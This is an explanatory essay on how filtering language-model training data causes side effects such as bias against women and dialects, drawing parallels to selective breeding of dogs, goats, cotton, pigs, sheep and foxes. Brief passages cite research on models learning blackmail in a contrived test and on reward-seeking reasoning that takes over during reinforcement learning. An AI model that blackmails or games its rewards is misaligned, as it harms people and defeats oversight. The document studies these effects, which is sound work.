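Loss can also fail to reveal a bias, as Welbl and colleagues proved for filters that screen a model's finished answers. If such a filter always accepts at least a share ε of the answers, and each answer is n tokens (word pieces) long, the loss per token can rise by at most -ln(ε)/n. For 100-token answers and a filter that accepts at least 1 percent, the limit is 0.046. A filter could therefore reject nearly everything about female actors and hardly change the loss. Welbl and colleagues suspect that the same problem affects measurements of filtered training data, so a small gap in loss is weak evidence that a filter has treated two groups alike.

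In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) controlled better for dialect by testing models on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and their equivalents in African American English. The two sets differed in dialect but hardly in content. They tried four ways of making GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, less toxic. One was fine-tuning on comments labeled nontoxic, which is close to filtering, and the other three steered or screened the model's output.

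The model's predictions got worse for both dialects, but more so for African American English and for tweets that mentioned minority identities. The steering methods had the largest effects. One of them multiplied perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". With another method at its strongest setting, perplexity was almost 400 times higher for African American English than for white-aligned English, up from about three times higher before steering. Filtering the training data would not necessarily have as large an effect, because the steering methods apply a biased judgment to every word the model writes.

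A more recent test covers more filters but measures only their effect on the data. Stranisci and Hardmeier reproduced seven published filters and ran them on five samples of web pages from August 2024, of about 103,000 documents each. They identified people named in the text, looked up each person's gender and origin, and counted how many mentions each filter removed. The table combines their figures for people of Western and post-colonial origin. Before filtering, women made up 21.5 percent of the mentions.

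| Filter | Mentions of men removed | Mentions of women removed | Women's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for C4 | 2.2% | 4.0% | 21.2% |
| HateBase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 21.4% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.13% | 21.5% |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 21.4% |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.2% | 0.8% | 21.4% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.4% | 12.4% | 22.1% |
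| Similarity to pages linked from Reddit | 44.3% | 33.2% | 24.7% |

All five filters against harmful content removed women at a higher rate than men, two of the classifiers at roughly three to four times the rate. But they removed so little text that women's share barely fell. The last two filters, which select for quality rather than screen for harm, removed much more text and so raised women's share by a much larger amount.

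The last quality filter in the table also raised the share of harmful sentences in the text by about a quarter. It kept 55 percent of all sentences but 69 percent of those that the other filters had flagged as harmful.

Stranisci and Hardmeier trained no models, so their results cannot show whether shifts this small would grow in training. They also counted only people with entries in Wikidata, a public database that misses nearly everyone who isn't famous. The filters they studied may not match what leading developers use now, since most recent technical reports describe filtering vaguely or not at all.

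### Real overlap and classifier error

A filter against sexual images can remove more women than men for two different reasons. The sexual images on the internet may really show more women. Or the classifier may wrongly flag harmless pictures of women, for instance because it has learned to treat a bare shoulder as a warning sign. The shift formula can separate the two. Let q_T be the share of the data removed correctly and q_F the share removed by mistake, with averages μ_T and μ_F on trait Y:

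shift = [q_T(μ - μ_T) + q_F(μ - μ_F)] / (1 - q)

Suppose that half of all pictures of people show women. A filter for sexual images correctly removes 1 percent of the pictures, 90 percent of which show women, and wrongly removes another 4 percent, 70 percent of which do. Women's share falls by 1.3 percentage points. The mistakes cause two-thirds of that drop, even though they are less skewed toward women than the correct removals. A perfect classifier would still lower women's share by 0.4 points, because sexual images show women more often than other pictures do.

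OpenAI named both causes for DALL·E 2 but did not measure them separately. Most of the images it removed were harmless, so mistakes could have had a large effect.

In text, the evidence for classifier error is strongest for dialect and identity words. Welbl and colleagues had people rate continuations of tweets by their most strictly filtered model. The raters found about the same low toxicity whether or not the tweets were in African American English, but Perspective API still scored the continuations of African American English tweets as more toxic. When this model continued standard test prompts, 30 percent of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". People judged most of the filtered models' highest-scoring output harmless.

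Xu and colleagues trace such errors to the comments used to train toxicity classifiers. Crowdworkers who don't know African American English often mistake it for abuse and label it toxic. But words for minorities do appear more often in toxic comments, because many of those comments attack minorities. A classifier trained on these comments can learn to treat the words themselves as toxic and then wrongly flag harmless text in another dataset.

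The occupations of the people whose names the filters removed in Stranisci and Hardmeier's test suggest that some of the overlap in web text is also real. Among the Western women removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not in the top five before filtering. The men removed had much the same occupations as the men in the unfiltered text. These filters were meant partly to remove pornography, and doing that will remove more women's names than men's however accurate the classifier is.

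Better labels and narrower categories can reduce filtering mistakes, but to offset a real overlap between traits, a developer has to reweight the remaining data or add new data. Removing single sentences instead of whole documents can help with both problems because it removes less harmless text along with the harmful part.

### Spots and bladder stones in Dalmatians

Dalmatian breeders seem to have caused a similar side effect through linkage disequilibrium between neighboring genes. Most mammals turn uric acid into allantoin, which dissolves easily in urine. Dalmatians instead pass large amounts of uric acid, which can form stones in the urinary tract. In *Mutations in the SLC2A9 Gene Cause Hyperuricosuria and Hyperuricemia in the Dog*, Bannasch, Safra and colleagues (2008) traced this to a variant of SLC2A9, a gene for a protein that transports uric acid. All 247 Dalmatians they tested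 had two copies of the variant, while none of the 378 dogs from 58 other breeds carried it.

Bannasch and colleagues think Dalmatian breeders probably unintentionally spread a variant of the SLC2A9 gene linked to bladder stones by selecting for bold, distinct spots. A gene that affects the spots appears to lie near SLC2A9 on chromosome 3. Repeatedly choosing the best-spotted dogs as parents would have spread the variant too, until every Dalmatian had two copies. The variant is likely older than the breed, because the researchers also found it in Bulldogs and Black Russian Terriers that had formed urinary stones.

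Geneticists have not yet identified the spot gene. Kawakami, Jensen and colleagues (2021), in *R-locus for roaned coat is associated with a tandem duplication*, compared 262 Dalmatians with 358 dogs that had roan coats, in which white and colored hairs are mixed. Their best marker for the spots was 2.9 million DNA letters from the SLC2A9 variant. Ninety-eight percent of the Dalmatians had two copies of this marker, compared with 2 percent of the roan dogs. All seven mixed-breed dogs with Dalmatian-like spots also had two copies, but four dogs without such spots did too, so the marker cannot fully explain the spots.

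By the time anyone understood the problem, no Dalmatians had the normal gene, so breeders could not solve it by selective breeding within the breed. Likewise, if a filter removed every picture of a female surgeon from an image collection, reweighting the remaining pictures could not replace the missing ones, and the developer would have to find some elsewhere.

The Dalmatians' normal version of the gene SLC2A9 came from a Pointer, in a cross that the veterinary association WSAVA dates to the 1970s. *The Dalmatian/Pointer Backcross Project*, from VIN, an online network for veterinarians, describes a single crossbred litter followed by five generations of breeding back to Dalmatians over seven years. Each of those generations halved the Pointer's average contribution to the pups' genes, but the breeder kept dogs that still had the Pointer's version of SLC2A9.

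One normal copy of the gene is enough to prevent the condition, and a urine test shows which pups are affected. In the backcross families that Bannasch and colleagues studied, the ratio of uric acid to creatinine, another waste product in urine, ranged from 0.23 to 0.47 in the low group and from 1.2 to 4.0 in the high group. *Linkage analysis with an interbreed backcross maps Dalmatian hyperuricosuria to CFA03* (2006) had earlier used the same families to narrow the search for the gene to a stretch of chromosome 3 with an estimated 24 genes.

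Most of the backcross dogs with low uric acid had spots within the size range the breed standard allows. If the SLC2A9 variant were necessary for such spots, backcrossing could not have produced these dogs. Recombination may have separated the Pointer's SLC2A9 from its spot gene in some of them. Others may have inherited both from the Pointer and still had spots large enough to meet the standard.

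## How a change in training data becomes a change in behavior

Dalmatians inherit high uric acid through a gene. In training, a document affects a model only by changing its weights, so the closest thing to inheritance is the rule that determines those changes.

### What one document does to a model

During training, a number called the loss, ℓ, measures how badly the model predicts an example. The gradient of the loss, ∇ℓ, lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight rose slightly. The simplest training method, stochastic gradient descent, moves the weights a small distance the opposite way:

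Δθ = -η∇ℓ

Here θ stands for all the weights, and the learning rate, η, sets the size of the step.

Behavior depends on the weights too. Let f_B measure behavior B, for example as the probability that the model insults a rude customer, and let ∇f_B be its gradient. For a small step, the change in B is approximately the inner product of this gradient and the step. To get the inner product, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results:

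Δf_B ≈ ∇f_B · Δθ = -η∇f_B · ∇ℓ

A document raises B if the weight changes that help the model predict the document also make B more likely, even if the document contains no example of B. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) found that removing sentences about one fact sometimes corrected a model's answer about another. For instance, without the sentences about Warsaw, a model could correctly pick Prague as the Czech capital, apparently because Warsaw was no longer a competing answer.

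Models usually train on a batch of examples at a time. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) treats the batch's step as a sum with one -η∇ℓ term for each example. Leaving out the flagged documents removes their terms, so compared with unfiltered training, the filter changes B by about:

η Σ ∇f_B · ∇ℓ(x)

The sum covers every flagged document x. To estimate a side effect, a developer would calculate the same sum with the gradient of a behavior the filter did not target.

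### Gradients in place of genes

Lande's equation, Δz = Gβ, predicts changes in several traits from the genetic covariances in G. Training has an equation of the same form. Suppose a step combines the gradients of several behaviors, with β_j as the amount of behavior j's gradient in the step. The change in behavior i is then the sum of (∇f_i · ∇f_j)β_j over all the behaviors. If a matrix K holds all these inner products, the changes are:

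Δf = Kβ

K takes the place of G. Its diagonal entries show how easily each behavior changes, and its off-diagonal entries show how much a push on one behavior changes another.

*Geometric framework for biological evolution* (Vanchurin, 2026) gives a formula that explains the resemblance. It treats an organism's genotype as the counterpart of a network's weights. A trait's gradient describes how the trait changes with small genetic differences, so the covariance between two traits depends on both gradients and on how the genotypes vary. If the genotypes varied equally and independently in every direction, the covariance matrix would be proportional to K.

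In a hypothetical model with only two weights, the gradient for insults is (1, 0) and the gradient for bluntness is (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, and their inner product is 0.6, which corresponds to a genetic correlation of 0.6. A step of (-1, 0) lowers insults by 1 and changes bluntness by 0.6 × (-1) + 0.8 × 0 = -0.6.

A step of (-1, 0.75) would also lower insults by 1, but it would leave bluntness unchanged. Cattle breeders do something similar when they select on residual methane to protect growth. A filter offers no such choice of step, because it removes whatever the flagged documents would have contributed:

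| Weight change the flagged documents would have caused | Effect of removal on insults | Effect of removal on bluntness |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | -1 | -0.6 |
| (1, 0.5) | -1 | -1.0 |
| (1, -0.75) | -1 | 0 |

All three filters reduce insults equally, but their side effects differ. A developer who knew K exactly would still need the gradients of the removed documents to predict how bluntness will change.

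If insults and bluntness had identical gradients, no small change to the model's weights could alter one without the other. Breeders face the same limit, because a combination of traits with no genetic variation should not respond to selection at all (*Method of Moments Estimation of High-Dimensional Covariance Using a Parametric Model*, 2026).

### What the shared mathematics proves

Frank's paper *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* derives a general equation for natural selection and most learning algorithms:

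Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

The force f is usually the slope of performance with respect to the parameters. The metric M is a matrix that rescales the step, b covers effects such as momentum from earlier steps, and ξ is random noise.

Frank starts with the Price equation for a population of parameter values and fits a straight line relating fitness to those values. The covariance in the Price equation then becomes the variance of the parameters multiplied by the slope of the line. If the population narrows to a single point, the slope becomes a gradient, and some other matrix has to replace the variance. The matrix that multiplies the slope or gradient, called M, depends on the method. It is the population's covariance matrix in natural selection, and the inverse of a matrix that describes curvature in Newton's method, an optimization technique. In plain gradient descent, M scales every direction equally.

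The derivation shows that these processes can share an equation, but it does not give M or f for a particular model. Frank calls the law "not an empirical hypothesis".

*Direct From Darwin* makes a related criticism, calling Frank's law "taxonomic rather than generative". It also proves that gradient descent can faithfully simulate the evolution of an asexual population if the programmer adds noise that matches the mutation rate and the change in the population's variance from one generation to the next. Adam, a popular training algorithm, also needs a change to its momentum term. Ordinary training does not add this noise, and cattle reproduce sexually, so the proof does not link language model training to cattle breeding.

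Vanchurin also treats Lande's equation as gradient ascent. In his account, the learning algorithm that evolution most resembles depends on how the metric relates to the covariance of the noise. Nobody has measured that relationship directly.

Any smooth function is approximately linear over a small enough step, so Δf = Kβ would hold for small steps whether or not breeding followed the same equation. The shared form is therefore not evidence that forecasts will be accurate. The same equation can describe a weight on a spring and a current in a circuit, but an engineer can't learn the circuit's resistance by measuring the spring.

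### Estimating the effect over a full training run

The one-step formula ignores how the rest of training responds when a document is missing. Influence functions are an attempt to account for this without training the model again. For one document x out of N, the estimated effect of removal is:

f_B(without x) - f_B(with x) ≈ (1/N) ∇f_B · H⁻¹∇ℓ(x)

H, the Hessian, is a matrix describing how the average training loss curves as the weights move away from their final values. Multiplying by its inverse reduces a document's estimated effect in directions where moving the weights would sharply raise the loss on the other data, and increases it in directions where the loss would barely rise. To estimate a filter's effect, the standard method adds up the estimates for all the removed documents.

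The formula requires training to have reached a minimum where the loss curves upward in every direction. Neural networks rarely meet these conditions. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, therefore interpret influence as how much a trained model responds when a sentence is given more weight, rather than as a direct prediction of what would happen if the model were retrained without that sentence. A language model's full Hessian is also far too large to invert, so researchers use approximations.

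Datamodels don't require the Hessian. Researchers train many models on different random subsets of the data, record a behavior in each model, and fit a regression that predicts the behavior from which examples were in the subset. They could also measure how two behaviors vary together across the trained models, as breeders do with traits in a herd. But the method needs too many training runs to be practical for pretraining a large model. It is also risky for predicting the effect of a filter, because a filter removes every flagged document, which a random subset almost never does.

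Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions by training GPT-2-sized models with and without sentences that contained a chosen grammatical pattern or fact. They kept the test questions that only the model with the full data got right, then checked whether the relevant sentences had the highest influence scores. In the largest dataset, up to 86 percent of the ten highest-scoring sentences had the right pattern for phrases like "there are few cars". The figure was at most 30 percent for reflexives, as in "the boy hurt himself", although a keyword search found those every time. For facts, it was at most 35 percent.

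The weakest of the three influence methods compared gradients without correcting for curvature, which is essentially what the inner product in the one-step formula does. Some of the apparent mistakes may be correct, because a sentence without the pattern can still be useful to the model. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" may help it learn "the boy hurt himself". Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier work on larger models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, where documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 percent of cases.

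Dai and colleagues studied 15 grammatical patterns in models with 67 million weights. For each pattern, they removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not contain it, about 2.5 percent of the text, and trained the models again. Accuracy on the pattern fell by 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points more than when they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The median difference was about 12 points.

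For five patterns, researchers could also remove 60,000 sentences that contained the pattern, and this reduced accuracy less. A filter that removes only visible examples of a behavior could therefore leave in much of the text that teaches it.

In the same experiment, removing the influential sentences for one pattern also lowered accuracy on related patterns by an average of 2.2 points, and on unrelated ones by 0.4. Grammatical similarity therefore gave some indication of where side effects would appear, though much less precisely than a forecast for each pair of patterns would.

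Adding up influence scores is an especially risky way to estimate a filter's effect, because a filter tends to remove similar documents. If a forum has a thousand nearly identical insulting posts, each has a small influence score because removing it leaves 999 others. Removing all of them could have a much larger effect than the sum of their scores. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, account for this overlap by adding a term for every pair of removed examples. With these terms, the estimates tracked the results of retraining substantially better in six tests on small models.

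Heo and colleagues also used the method to choose fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. Standard influence scores did worse than choosing examples at random, while the corrected version beat earlier methods on five of seven tasks. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) applies influence functions to models with billions of weights to find examples that promote toxicity, then penalizes those examples during training instead of just removing them. Influence functions can evidently find useful examples for models of this size. It is much less certain how accurately they predict the effects of a large pretraining filter, because checking would require another expensive training run.

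### One model with changing gradients

A breeder predicts the average of many offspring, so much of the chance variation between individual animals cancels out. A developer usually trains one model, so the chance effects of that run are not averaged out. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained copies of one small model in 60 runs, using rewards that each copy set for itself. The runs used the same prompts in the same order, but the resulting models' stated identities ranged from Llama-3 to the Guardian Angel of China.

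Chance affects results unusually strongly when a model sets its own rewards, so results from ordinary filtering should vary less. Still, a developer needs several runs to tell a side effect from chance variation. Dai and colleagues repeated their tests from five starting points, while Sindlinger and colleagues used only one starting point for each amount of data.

The gradients also change during training. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on the features of animals and plants. Early on, as the network learned to tell animals from plants, an example about a dog helped it learn about a sparrow. Later, as it learned to tell mammals from birds, the same example made it harder to learn about the sparrow. Retraining without the dog example confirmed this change. Lee and colleagues also found sudden changes in influence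 in language models.

In the small network, leaving out an example only while its influence was at its peak did more damage than leaving it out at other times, so a filter's effect can depend on when the flagged documents would have appeared. Breeders face a milder version of this problem because selection gradually changes G. *The statistical mechanics of a polygenic character* (2010) raises the question of how fast G changes. A developer can measure K again at any point in training, but a forecast made before training begins requires later values of K, which do not exist yet.

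Some kinds of training are more predictable. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* reports that in tests of 13 language models and 10 algorithms, the dominant part of the weight change grew linearly during training. A developer could use early results to predict the rest of such a run, but not how it would have gone with different data.

### Thresholds and saturation

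Breeding theory predicts that a weaker filter will shrink the main effect and the side effect by the same proportion, but a model's behavior may not change so evenly. Suppose a weight change lowers the log-odds of an insult by 1, where log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio between the chance that it happens and the chance that it doesn't. An insult with a 50 percent probability falls to 27 percent, a drop of 23 percentage points, but one with a 1 percent probability falls to about 0.4 percent, a drop of less than one point.

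Soubki and colleagues found a sharper threshold in their experiment with arithmetic hints. They also tracked 15 internal features of another model during reinforcement learning. Features that initially occurred with high rewards generally strengthened, and those that occurred with low rewards generally weakened. Most of this change happened in the first three to five of the 20 updates, although the model's answers kept improving after that. The initial correlations predicted the direction of change but not its size, so a developer who extrapolated from the early trend would have greatly overestimated the effect.

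### The data that remain

The sum over flagged documents assumes that the developer removes them and puts nothing in their place. Developers often keep the length of training fixed, so the model sees the remaining documents more often. Call an example's effect on behavior B its push, -η∇f_B · ∇ℓ. If the filter removes a share q of N examples, and the remaining examples fill the gap evenly, B changes by about:

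Nq(average push of the kept examples - average push of the removed examples)

This equals N times the shift formula for filtered data, where the trait is each example's push. Removing a document that helps the model learn an ability can therefore improve that ability, if its replacement helps more.

Suppose a filter removes 50 of 1,000 documents. Each removed document would have raised a grammar score by 0.5 units, and each of the others raises it by 1. If training becomes shorter, the model scores 25 units lower than it would have without the filter. If training repeats 50 of the remaining documents to stay the same length, the model scores 25 units higher. The gain will probably be smaller in practice, because a model usually learns less from text it has already seen.

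A fair test of a filter therefore needs a comparison model trained with the same amount of unflagged text removed. Dai and colleagues made this comparison by removing text at random, which makes it unlikely that the larger losses came from having less data or repeating the rest more often.

Replacing flagged material can also change a model's behavior more than removing it does. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied unwanted behaviors that models picked up in fine-tuning, including blackmail in a contrived test and confusion about dates. They found small sets of prompts where having a different model write the answers removed the behavior, but dropping the prompts did not. Dropping a prompt only removes the original answer's contribution to the gradient, while replacing the answer also adds a new contribution.

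### Training after the filter

The effects of filtering pretraining data may not last, because fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change the weights again. These later steps can bring back the flagged behavior, cancel a side effect, or make either harder to see.

*Physics of RL* explores this with a toy mathematical model of reward-seeking, in which a system reasons about how to earn a high reward. Making this reasoning rarer at the start did not stop it from taking over if the later training was varied enough. Multiplying the variety of training by a roughly constant factor could offset each tenfold reduction in the reasoning's starting probability.

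Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* emphasizes "rich-get-richer dynamics", in which a model's starting tendencies carry through reinforcement learning. If a model writes eight answers to each prompt, a behavior with a 1 percent probability per answer appears at least once in about 8 percent of the groups of eight. At 0.01 percent, it appears in only about 0.08 percent. Training cannot reward an answer that the model never writes, so a filter that makes a behavior rare may prevent it from spreading in a short run. In a longer or more varied run, the same filter may only delay the behavior, and a test before reinforcement learning would miss its return.

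## What happened when breeders selected against an unwanted trait

Breeders have tried for more than a century to remove horns, toxins, fear and disease from animals and crops. Some programs damaged fertility or left plants exposed to pests. In others, researchers looked for harm and found almost none.

### Horns in goats and cattle

Horned goats injure people and each other, so many farmers remove the horn buds of young kids, which is painful. Some goats are naturally hornless, and breeders were already developing hornless strains in the nineteenth century. As they did, more and more of the animals turned out to be intersex, with a mixture of male and female characteristics. *Identification of a Goat Intersexuality-Associated Novel Variant Through Genome-Wide Resequencing and Hi-C* puts the proportion worldwide at 4 to 15 percent. The upper figure probably applies only to certain breeds,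 since *Clinical, Histological and Genetic Characterisation of a Disorder of Sexual Development* reports a maximum of 10 to 15 percent in some breeds.

The first sign of trouble in hornless goat flocks was an excess of apparent males, some of which were genetic females with two X chromosomes. In goats, the same DNA change removes the horns and causes the infertility, whereas the Dalmatians' bladder stones probably spread because of a neighboring gene. *The Complex and Diverse Genetic Architecture of the Absence of Horns (Polledness)* (Simon, Drögemüller and Lühken, 2022) explains that one copy of the change is enough to prevent horns, while a genetic female with two copies becomes intersex and infertile. Genetic males with two copies generally do not become intersex, although there are unconfirmed reports of fertility problems.

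The outcome therefore depends on which goats a breeder mates:

| Buck | Doe | Kids without horns | Genetic females that are intersex |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | Horned | 50% | 0% |
| One copy | One copy | 75% | 25% |
| Two copies | Horned | 100% | 0% |
| Two copies | One copy | 100% | 50% |

*The percentages are the averages expected from ordinary inheritance.*

A breeder who mates hornless bucks only with horned does avoids the problem but has to keep horned does. Genetic testing now makes such matings easier to plan by identifying goats with two copies of the hornless variant. Even so, Simon and colleagues write that nobody can yet establish a fully hornless and fertile flock.

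As the DNA change spreads through a flock, intersexuality increases faster than hornlessness, whereas the breeders' formula makes a side effect grow in proportion to the main effect. Suppose the change makes up 10 percent of the gene copies in a flock that mates at random. About 19 percent of the goats will be hornless, and 1 percent of the genetic females will be intersex. At 50 percent, the figures are 75 and 25 percent. Hornlessness has become about four times as common and intersexuality 25 times as common, so a small trial conducted while the change was rare could easily have missed the problem.

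Geneticists traced the condition in 2001 to a missing stretch of about 11,700 DNA letters near FOXL2, a gene that ovaries need to develop. Researchers later found that a copied segment of about 480,000 letters sits in the gap. According to *Becoming female*, goats engineered to lack FOXL2 developed the same sex reversal, so losing that gene's activity is enough to explain it. How the change prevents horns is less certain. Simon and colleagues suggest that the inserted segment may turn on FOXL2 in the horn buds, where it is normally inactive.

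Cattle breeders have removed horns without this trouble. All Aberdeen Angus cattle are hornless, and the studies that Simon and colleagues review found no effect of hornlessness on cows' milk yield, udder health or fertility. Hornless beef bulls also did as well as horned ones in performance tests. The DNA changes that make cattle hornless are different from the one in goats. Goat breeders would therefore have been wrong to take reassurance from the experience with cattle, even though both groups were selecting against the same trait.

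### Cotton without its toxin

Cotton plants store a toxin called gossypol in small glands throughout their leaves, stems and seeds. For every 100 kilograms of fiber, a crop produces about 150 kilograms of seed, which is rich in oil and protein. But gossypol makes the untreated seed unsafe for people and animals such as pigs, and the industry estimates that removing it adds 20 percent to processing costs. In the 1950s researchers described a mutant cotton without glands, and breeders in several countries tried to develop it into a commercial crop.

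The glands also protect the plant from pests. Zhang and Wedegaertner (2021) review decades of trials in which glandless cotton suffered more damage, in *Genetics and Breeding for Glandless Upland Cotton With Improved Yield Potential*. In California, glandless plants had 2.5 times as many of one plant bug, which reduced the number of bolls by 57 percent. In New Mexico, beet armyworms survived two to six times as often on a glandless variety as on an ordinary one. Beetles that usually did no damage to cotton fed heavily on the glandless plants, and rodents preferred them.

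The damage varied with the pest and the variety. Boll weevils, once among the worst cotton pests in the United States, were generally no worse on glandless plants than on ordinary ones. In one cage experiment, 32 glandless lines supported about twice as many plant bugs as an ordinary variety, but 20 others did not differ from it in plant bug numbers. Other genes can evidently make up for some of the lost protection.

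Removing the glands also made cotton more sensitive to the weedkiller prometryn, a side effect few people would have predicted from the glands' role against insects. After treatment, glandless plants yielded 44 to 66 percent less than nearly identical plants with glands.

Glandless varieties tend to yield less fiber even without heavy pest damage, mostly because breeders kept improving ordinary cotton after most of them had lost interest in glandless cotton. Zhang and Wedegaertner found a yield gap of 10 to 20 percent between the best old glandless lines and commercial varieties, and estimated that closing it would take 7 to 13 years of breeding. In their program, breeders crossed a glandless variety with a higher-yielding ordinary one and selected among the descendants. The result, Acala 1517-18 GLS, produced 93 percent as much fiber as its ordinary parent and 30 percent more than its glandless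 parent.

Changes in farming have also made glandless cotton more practical. The plants are still more vulnerable to pests, but this matters less where pests are scarce. Eradication campaigns have largely rid American cotton of boll weevils and pink bollworms, and many farmers grow cotton with added bacterial genes that kill caterpillars. In one experiment, glandless plants with those genes killed nearly all bollworm larvae, while 24 to 33 percent survived on ordinary cotton without them. The New Mexico breeders have run their trials without insecticide since 2010 and have not had serious fiber losses from the main pests.

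Genetic engineers took a narrower approach. They silenced an enzyme the plant uses to make gossypol, but only in the seed. *Elucidation of Nuclear and Organellar Genomes of Gossypium hirsutum* reports a reduction of about 98 percent in seed gossypol and describes the trait as stable over several generations.

In *Constitutive and induced insect resistance in RNAi-mediated ultra-low gossypol cottonseed cotton*, Hagenbucher, Eisenring and colleagues (2019) tested whether the rest of the plant kept its defense. They fed leaves from two engineered lines and their unmodified parent variety to caterpillars of the African cotton leafworm. On mature leaves from undamaged plants, the caterpillars grew about equally well on all three. The seedlings' first leaves form inside the seed, so in the engineered lines they had also lost most of their gossypol. On these leaves, caterpillars reached an average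 of 29 milligrams in a week on the parent variety and 43 and 50 milligrams on the engineered lines.

A less expected difference appeared in plants that caterpillars had already attacked. Cotton normally responds to this damage by making more defensive chemicals. New caterpillars then reached only 6 milligrams on the ordinary plants, compared with 10 and 12 on the two engineered lines. Gossypol levels do not explain this, because one engineered line had about as much gossypol in its mature leaves as the ordinary variety. Hagenbucher and colleagues suspect some other chemical change, but still consider the plants' resistance largely intact. American regulators approved one of the two lines in 2018.

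### Stress deaths in lean pigs

Pig breeders selecting against fat spread a harmful gene variant that they later had to remove. The variant, a single changed DNA letter in the gene RYR1, makes a channel in muscle cells release too much calcium. Affected pigs can overheat and die from the stress of being handled or transported. The anesthetic gas halothane triggers the same reaction, so RYR1 is often called the halothane gene. *Joint analysis of quantitative trait loci and major-effect causative mutations* explains that the muscles of affected pigs turn acidic unusually quickly after slaughter, which makes the meat pale, soft and wet.

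The same variant makes carcasses leaner. It was common in the Pietrain, a very lean breed. *Genetic Variability of Loci Affecting Meat Quality and Production* reports that it entered commercial herds through Pietrain boars, which breeders brought in to reduce back fat. Buyers got the lean meat they wanted, but some of it was poor, and some pigs died on the way to slaughter.

Pigs develop the full stress syndrome only if they have two copies of the variant. *Diversity across major and candidate genes in European local pig breeds* found that the variant made up 21 percent of the copies of the gene in the Krškopolje, a Slovenian breed. With random mating, about 4 percent of these pigs would have two copies of the variant and a third would have one. A breeder who rejected only pigs that reacted to halothane would keep nearly all the pigs with one copy.

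A DNA test solved this problem by detecting single copies, and producers used it to remove the variant from their herds. *A defect in dystrophin causes a novel porcine stress syndrome* cites research, done before the variant became rare, in which half of the pigs that arrived dead or dying at packing plants had at least one copy. By 2006, the figure among dead and immobile pigs was about 5 percent. This drop suggests that the test worked, but it doesn't show how many deaths the test prevented, since pigs also die for other reasons.

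Many pigs without the variant still react to halothane, and these pigs are more likely to collapse after handling. The dystrophin study traced one such syndrome to a defect in a different gene, which a test for the RYR1 variant would not detect. Producers also lost the leanness that came with the variant, because they could not keep its benefit without its harm. *Pig Genome Editing for Agriculture* lists other genes that affect fat and muscle, so breeders could still breed leaner pigs in other ways.

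### Sheep that resist scrapie

Scrapie is a fatal brain disease of sheep, and variants of the prion protein gene strongly affect which animals get it. European governments promoted breeding for resistance, partly because they feared that sheep might also carry the agent of mad cow disease. *Investigation of a Simple Model for Within-Flock Transmission of Scrapie* describes the method, in which farmers breed from rams with two copies of the most resistant variant. European rules from 2001 also required some flocks to cull rams with the most susceptible variant.

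Some farmers said that sheep susceptible to scrapie were hardier, which would have meant that selecting against the disease weakened their flocks. *Lambs with Scrapie Susceptible Genotypes Have Higher Postnatal Survival*, based on two flocks of Scottish Blackface sheep, seemed to support them. Lambs with a moderately susceptible variant were more likely to survive than those with the resistant one.

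Gubbins, Cook and colleagues (2009) then examined the question on a much larger scale in *Associations between lamb survival and prion protein genotype*. They followed more than 38,000 lambs of ten breeds in 128 British flocks from birth to 120 days, and 2,427 of the lambs died. The researchers accounted for litter size, sex, the mother's age and other influences on survival, and analyzed each breed with and without adjusting for birth weight.

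Only one of these 20 analyses found a significant link between survival and the prion gene. In Charollais sheep, lambs with one resistant and one highly susceptible copy had 2.7 times the risk of death of lambs with two resistant copies. Breeders were already selecting against the highly susceptible variant, so the link, if real, would make their program more beneficial. The link may be a coincidence, because at a 5 percent significance threshold, about one analysis in 20 will find a link by chance. Scottish Blackface lambs showed a pattern similar to the earlier finding, but it was far from significant.

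These results make a large loss of lambs unlikely, though a modest effect could have gone undetected. In the Charollais, for example, the 95 percent interval for lambs with one moderately susceptible copy ran from a 29 percent lower risk of death to a 15 percent higher one. All the flocks belonged to the national scrapie program, so few lambs still had the highly susceptible variant and none had two copies of it. Gubbins and colleagues therefore could not test whether such lambs were unusually hardy.

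*Expanding Possibilities for Intervention against Small Ruminant Lentiviruses* reviews studies that looked for other side effects, in reproduction, wool, growth, body type and milk. Most found no link between these traits and the scrapie variants. As with hornless cattle, breeders seem to have removed an unwanted trait with little or no harm to the other traits that researchers checked.

### Tame foxes

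The best-known claim about side effects of selecting against a behavior comes from a fox-breeding experiment in Siberia. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev started with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes from fur farms and bred from those that reacted least fearfully when a person put a hand into the cage. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* (Kistner, Zink and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 5 percent of the males and 20 percent of the females became parents in each generation. If fearfulness followed a normal curve, the average selection intensity was about 1.7, roughly 15 times that of removing the most fearful 5 percent.

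Within about ten generations, many of the foxes whined for human attention and wagged their tails. Belyaev also reported floppy ears, curled tails, white patches and changes in the breeding season. Trut called these "remarkable transformations" in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). The experiment became the main evidence for a domestication syndrome, a set of physical traits that supposedly appears when people select animals for tameness.

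*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) challenged this account. The foxes descended from animals that farmers on Prince Edward Island in Canada had bred since the late nineteenth century. A 1922 photograph shows a farmer holding one of them in his arms. The farmers had deliberately bred for white markings, and some of their adult foxes had floppy ears.

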